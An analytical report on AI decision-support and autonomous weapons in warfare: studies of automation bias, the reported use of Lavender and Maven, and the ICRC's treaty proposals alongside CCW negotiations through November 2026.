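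*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian study in which participants in simulated battles had to decide whether to shoot. Only some had software that labelled people and objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* raises the possibility that users sometimes ignore the tool's data.

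Evidence on explanations is mixed. In the Israeli study, explanatory features reduced distrust and led users to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky reports that people given more detailed information trusted the system as much as they trusted human officers. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right, and the ICRC wants explanations mainly so that users can catch wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that the best designs make users examine the output critically and verify it independently. An interface that asks the analyst to record a reason for doubt before showing the program's score might therefore work better than one that adds a paragraph of justification.

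This evidence doesn't show what happens in combat. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and put no lives at risk. They had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, but the rounds also differed in how much of the aircraft they could see, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. A reader of Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the Israeli study, suggested that the personnel might have behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. Long experience with a tool could matter too. Kahn and colleagues cite an older review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 correct flags may stop looking closely at the next one, an effect that a short experiment can't reproduce.

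The experiments also differ from the screening example because Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance only in rounds where participants could verify the answer by looking at the picture. In the screening example, nobody could tell from a photograph that a man who phoned a fighter is the fighter's cousin.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known wartime case is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare* recounts reports that the system identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per target, the review would take about 12,300 hours, or roughly a month's work for 50 analysts, so a large army could have checked the targets properly.

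The Israeli military rejected the reports in 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, described its systems as tools for analysts, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE likewise says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later press investigation, think the early reports of decisions made within seconds are probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

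Critics are less concerned with who formally approves a strike than with how much that person can contribute. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli practice and argue that such tools may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't answer this objection if analysts lack the time to follow it. Records of how long they spent on each name, and how often they rejected one, would do much to settle the dispute. The after-action reviews the ICRC recommends would collect some of this information, but it doesn't recommend that armies publish it.

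The reports of 20-second approvals and an experiment in which Israeli personnel distrusted a similar tool could both be accurate. The experiment measured individuals' preferences, whereas soldiers in a war act on orders and may have to meet demands for speed. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell personnel to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation and not with the operator's psychology. On this evidence, the ICRC's recommendation on procedures may matter more than its recommendation on training.

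### The value of speed and the cost of delay

As in 2019, the ICRC accepts that faster analysis can help spare civilians. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, as one source for the proportionality assessment. Software can also gather public information about where civilians are in a city, or help a commander pick the weapon that will harm the fewest of them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which the system handles technical details and people spend more time on choices such as how to comply with IHL. In *Algorithms of war* (2023), ICRC advisers Stewart and Hinds had questioned whether the tools would deliver the promised benefits for civilians and for the pace of operations.

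People can also die when operators distrust a system that is correct. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Militaries can gain a lot of speed from these systems. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, an American system that combines data and helps to identify targets, a US Army corps needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days to reach them. An army that pauses while its enemy doesn't may lose soldiers. If a rocket crew is about to fire on a town, waiting can also lead to civilian deaths.

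That objection is strong when the target is a rocket crew, because a launcher may move within minutes. It is weak for lists of names, since a suspected fighter who sleeps at home will often be there tomorrow. The ICRC asks armies to slow down only at certain points, and the software could save more time than those pauses take. If a program cuts six hours of analysis to ten minutes, an army that then spends 20 minutes checking the result still saves five and a half hours.

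The ICRC's recommendations would improve each decision to attack, but they don't limit how many attacks an army may carry out. Shereshevsky argues, with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find every lawful target. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Even if people checked every target properly and every strike was lawful, the total destruction could far exceed what earlier armies could cause. Shereshevsky suggests stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on these tools, such as a presumption of illegality above a fixed level of civilian harm. He presents his argument as theory, not an experimental finding, and accepts that armies might have pursued widespread destruction in such wars even without the software.

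## Writing the ICRC's proposals into a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, whereas its advice on decision support is not binding. In March 2024 it sent the UN Secretary-General wording that drafters could use. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting all others, for example by limiting their targets, area and time of operation. The bans would cover developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons as well as using them. The treaty would also bind rebels in a civil war on the territory of a state that had joined it.

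Under this wording, a user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, especially what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict its effects and limit them as the law requires. A weapon that fails either requirement is "unpredictable" and illegal. The ICRC had therefore already gone beyond its 2021 wording, which covered only effects.

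### The ban on weapons that target people

The other ban would apply to a weapon that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Because the ban depends on what the weapon detects, it would not cover a weapon that recognises tanks, even though that weapon kills their crews.

The legal case is that a soldier's protection often depends on intentions and context, but a target profile contains only what sensors can measure. In its December 2025 legal paper, the ICRC compares a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender with a soldier about to shoulder one and fire. The two movements could look alike to a sensor. States also haven't agreed on a signal for surrender. The United States and Canada treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender.

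Wounded soldiers are just as hard to recognise. They may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical care. A civilian's protection can depend on motive, which a camera cannot detect. Someone who steals weapons from a base loses protection during the theft if they do it to help the other side, but not if they do it for personal gain.

A person's status may also change "within seconds", for example when a bullet hits them. The user of an autonomous weapon, however, made the legal assessment when they activated it, perhaps hours earlier. The ICRC adds that an army using such weapons in swarms might violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

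Taken alone, this argument supports a very short limit on how long an autonomous weapon may operate almost as well as it supports a complete ban. An artillery shell can't detect a raised hand either, and the law doesn't ban artillery. Gunners do choose which trench to hit and when, so their information is usually fresher, and an observer can tell them to stop. But an autonomous weapon that operated for one minute over a trench full of soldiers, with someone watching, would be hard to distinguish from artillery on these grounds. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations.

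The ICRC gave further reasons in its working paper of August 2026. Police and other security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. These risks make a better case for a complete ban, since a time limit on wartime use does nothing about a stolen weapon. Yet the paper's draft ban mentions only developing and using the weapons, and no longer producing, stockpiling or transferring them. The omission is odd for an organisation worried about proliferation, unless the ICRC expected the draft's separate rule on transfers to fill the gap.

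### Agency, responsibility and dignity

The ICRC also considers these weapons ethically unacceptable. It argues that killing people through a machine process undermines the agency of the person who uses force and the dignity of the person who dies. The user starts the process but never decides to kill this particular person, so it is harder to say that anyone is morally responsible for that choice. The victim dies because sensor readings matched a pattern, and no one has considered the victim as a human being.

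The ICRC connects its moral argument to law through the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes the October 2023 appeal in which Guterres and Spoljaric made the moral argument more bluntly, calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

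The ethical argument is a reason to worry about autonomous killing in general, so it doesn't explain why the ban should cover only weapons that detect people. A tank crew has as much dignity as an infantry squad, and the user of an anti-tank weapon doesn't choose which crew will die. The ICRC's distinction between people and objects makes more sense as law, because a tank normally remains a lawful target for as long as the battle lasts, whereas an infantryman stops being one when he surrenders.

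On 3 December 2026, the ICRC again described its proposed ban as urgent in *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a post on its law and policy blog.

### Mines, blinding lasers and exploding bullets

Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent because the victim sets them off. States first restricted them through a CCW protocol on mines in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996, which required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. A large majority of states decided that this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. The ICRC takes its phrase "presence, proximity or contact" from these rules.

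The number of mine victims has fallen greatly since then. A mine can remain dangerous for decades after a war, and it reacts to a child as it does to a soldier. But engineers can make an autonomous weapon switch itself off after an hour, and its sensors might one day tell a child from a soldier. The comparison with mines is therefore strongest for crude, long-lasting weapons and weaker for a drone with a short battery life, though such a drone would still have trouble recognising surrender.

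The bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers are another kind of precedent. States renounced certain exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, and a later CCW protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC counts these among the most successful weapons bans because states agreed to them before armies had fielded the weapons, so no army had to give up a weapon it relied on.

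However, states banned those weapons because of the injuries they cause, and a bullet from an autonomous gun makes the same wound as one from a soldier's rifle. The precedents do support acting early, but there may be little time left for that. The ICRC says armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects, not people, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cites growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

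Compliance would also be harder to check. A blinding laser is a distinct piece of hardware, but an army might turn an anti-tank drone into an anti-personnel one by loading a new target profile. The ICRC's 2024 submission suggests that a treaty may need verification rules but says that work on them shouldn't delay the bans. It notes that the CCW protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention have no such rules. However, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining that convention.

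The best precedent for the restrictions on other autonomous weapons may be the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its ban exempts some munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object and able to self-destruct and self-deactivate. These sensor-fused munitions are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, so states have already written a treaty that allows autonomous weapons against objects, with limits on their number and lifespan.

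### The text that states discussed in 2026

In Geneva, the CCW expert group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The March 2026 session used the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In its working paper, the ICRC responded to a version from July. The table compares both with the ICRC's wording of March 2024.

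| Subject | ICRC, March 2024 | States' draft, December 2025 | States' draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Ban if the user can't understand, predict and explain the functioning, or can't predict and limit the effects | Ban on use if the user can't anticipate and limit the effects in an attack | Same approach as in December |
| Explainability | Part of the ban | No requirement | A requirement, with predictability, reliability and traceability |
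| Human judgement and control | A guiding principle, not necessarily a written rule | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A requirement with specific measures |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | No ban | No ban |
| Objects that weapons may target | Military objectives by nature | "Military objects" | No such restriction |

The ICRC gained most on explainability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January consultation noted that the December draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft included that language and explainability, but it made explainability one of the requirements for a weapon's whole life cycle rather than part of the test for a ban. A well-tested but opaque weapon would be more likely to avoid a ban under this text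 than under the ICRC's 2024 wording.

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft's ban on using weapons whose effects they can't anticipate and limit, rather than offering a new definition of "unpredictable". It argued that this ban and the explainability requirement together put the existing law on indiscriminate weapons into practice. It asked for two additions, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature. It referred states to its legal paper, which keeps the wider ban, for its other demands. The ICRC seems to have decided that an imperfect text was better than none, since it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations even without the additions.

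In 2024 the ICRC accepted that a treaty might not mention human control, as long as the detailed rules achieved the same result, but by August 2026 it was defending an explicit requirement. The meaning of that requirement is less clear. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes debates over "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the September 2025 session. The December draft partly defined the phrase. A person would assess the legal obligations, and the system could not significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during use, without human intervention. But under the draft, states only "should" ensure these measures, whereas the ICRC's 2024 restrictions used "shall".

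The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. The final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The weapon must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without a human operator intervening.

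In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The looser phrase "operating together" might cover any sensor or analysis program that can send information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review all of these as weapons, and Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

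### The case against new rules

Few governments deny that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and states affirmed that it does in the UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They disagree about whether that law is enough. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options delegations have proposed, including a non-binding instrument and no further legal measures.

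Russia argued in a 2019 working paper to the expert group that states could address the concerns by faithfully applying existing law. In a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, the United States argued that states should encourage such technology, not stigmatise it, because it could reduce civilian casualties. If that is right, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

Some states put more weight on national legal reviews. In a 2023 debate recorded by the United Nations, Australia called them "a critical guardrail" and announced a second expert workshop on reviewing autonomous weapons. It also wanted the group to work out prohibitions and regulations based on IHL.

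Another objection is that "unpredictable" is too vague to enforce. Reviewers can check parts of the ICRC's test, such as whether the user knows how the sensors work and what the target profile is. But the test also requires "a reasonable degree of certainty", and two honest reviewers could disagree about what is reasonable. They could also disagree about "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions, yet armies have applied those terms for decades. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to add technical detail than to have no rule. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a technical annex, as the CCW's 1996 mines protocol does.

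The ICRC replies that existing law doesn't answer every question and that states read it differently. Suppose two countries buy the same drone. One believes that an attack begins when the operator activates the drone, so it requires the operator to assess every possible strike in advance. The other believes that the attack begins only when the drone selects a target, and approves the drone with fewer conditions. Both reviewed the drone in good faith, but they may never find out that they disagree, because the December 2025 draft only encouraged states to share their review practices and allowed for military and commercial secrecy.

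This convincingly answers the claim that national reviews suffice, even though the ICRC accepts that rigorous reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants. The ICRC also argues that common rules would help developers by clarifying their obligations and sparing them costly redesigns. But a treaty removes disagreement only if states read its wording the same way. States that differ over the law may agree on a phrase because each can interpret it differently, and Sari's analysis suggests that this has already happened with the definition.

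### Who supports a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement to the expert group. Varella (2026) reports that more than 40 states supported negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft when the March 2026 session began, and over 70 by the end. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. In November, halfway through the CCW's Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots reported a count of 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The last figure may not be directly comparable, because it refers to support for a binding instrument rather than for negotiating on a particular draft.

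At a UN meeting in New York in May 2025, most of the states calling for a treaty also advocated a strict prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons, the first of the ICRC's proposed bans (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

Russia and the United States oppose binding rules, or at least have resisted committing to them, but they don't reject human control as such. The ICRC's 2024 submission cites a 2023 Russian working paper among those that stress the importance of human control. The disagreement is about whether other states should be able to hold Russia and the United States to a particular version of it.

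The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. But Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted would have been enough, if all of them had been willing to proceed over the objections of major military powers. A treaty would not bind those powers if they refused to join it. The ICRC acknowledges this weakness in the mine ban, where military powers have been reluctant to give up the weapon before their potential adversaries do.

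### The decision of November 2026

On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric appealed to states again, describing the Review Conference in November as "the clearest path available" towards negotiating a binding instrument. Their 2023 appeal had asked states to conclude such negotiations by 2026, but now they were asking states to start them. The ICRC's working paper, posted on 28 August, proposed a mandate to negotiate in 2027. During the conference, the ICRC warned states in its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

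On 21 November, governments at the conference gave experts two years to draw up international rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The ICRC has asked for binding rules since 2021, so its central request is still undecided, and its goal of finishing negotiations by 2026 is out of reach.
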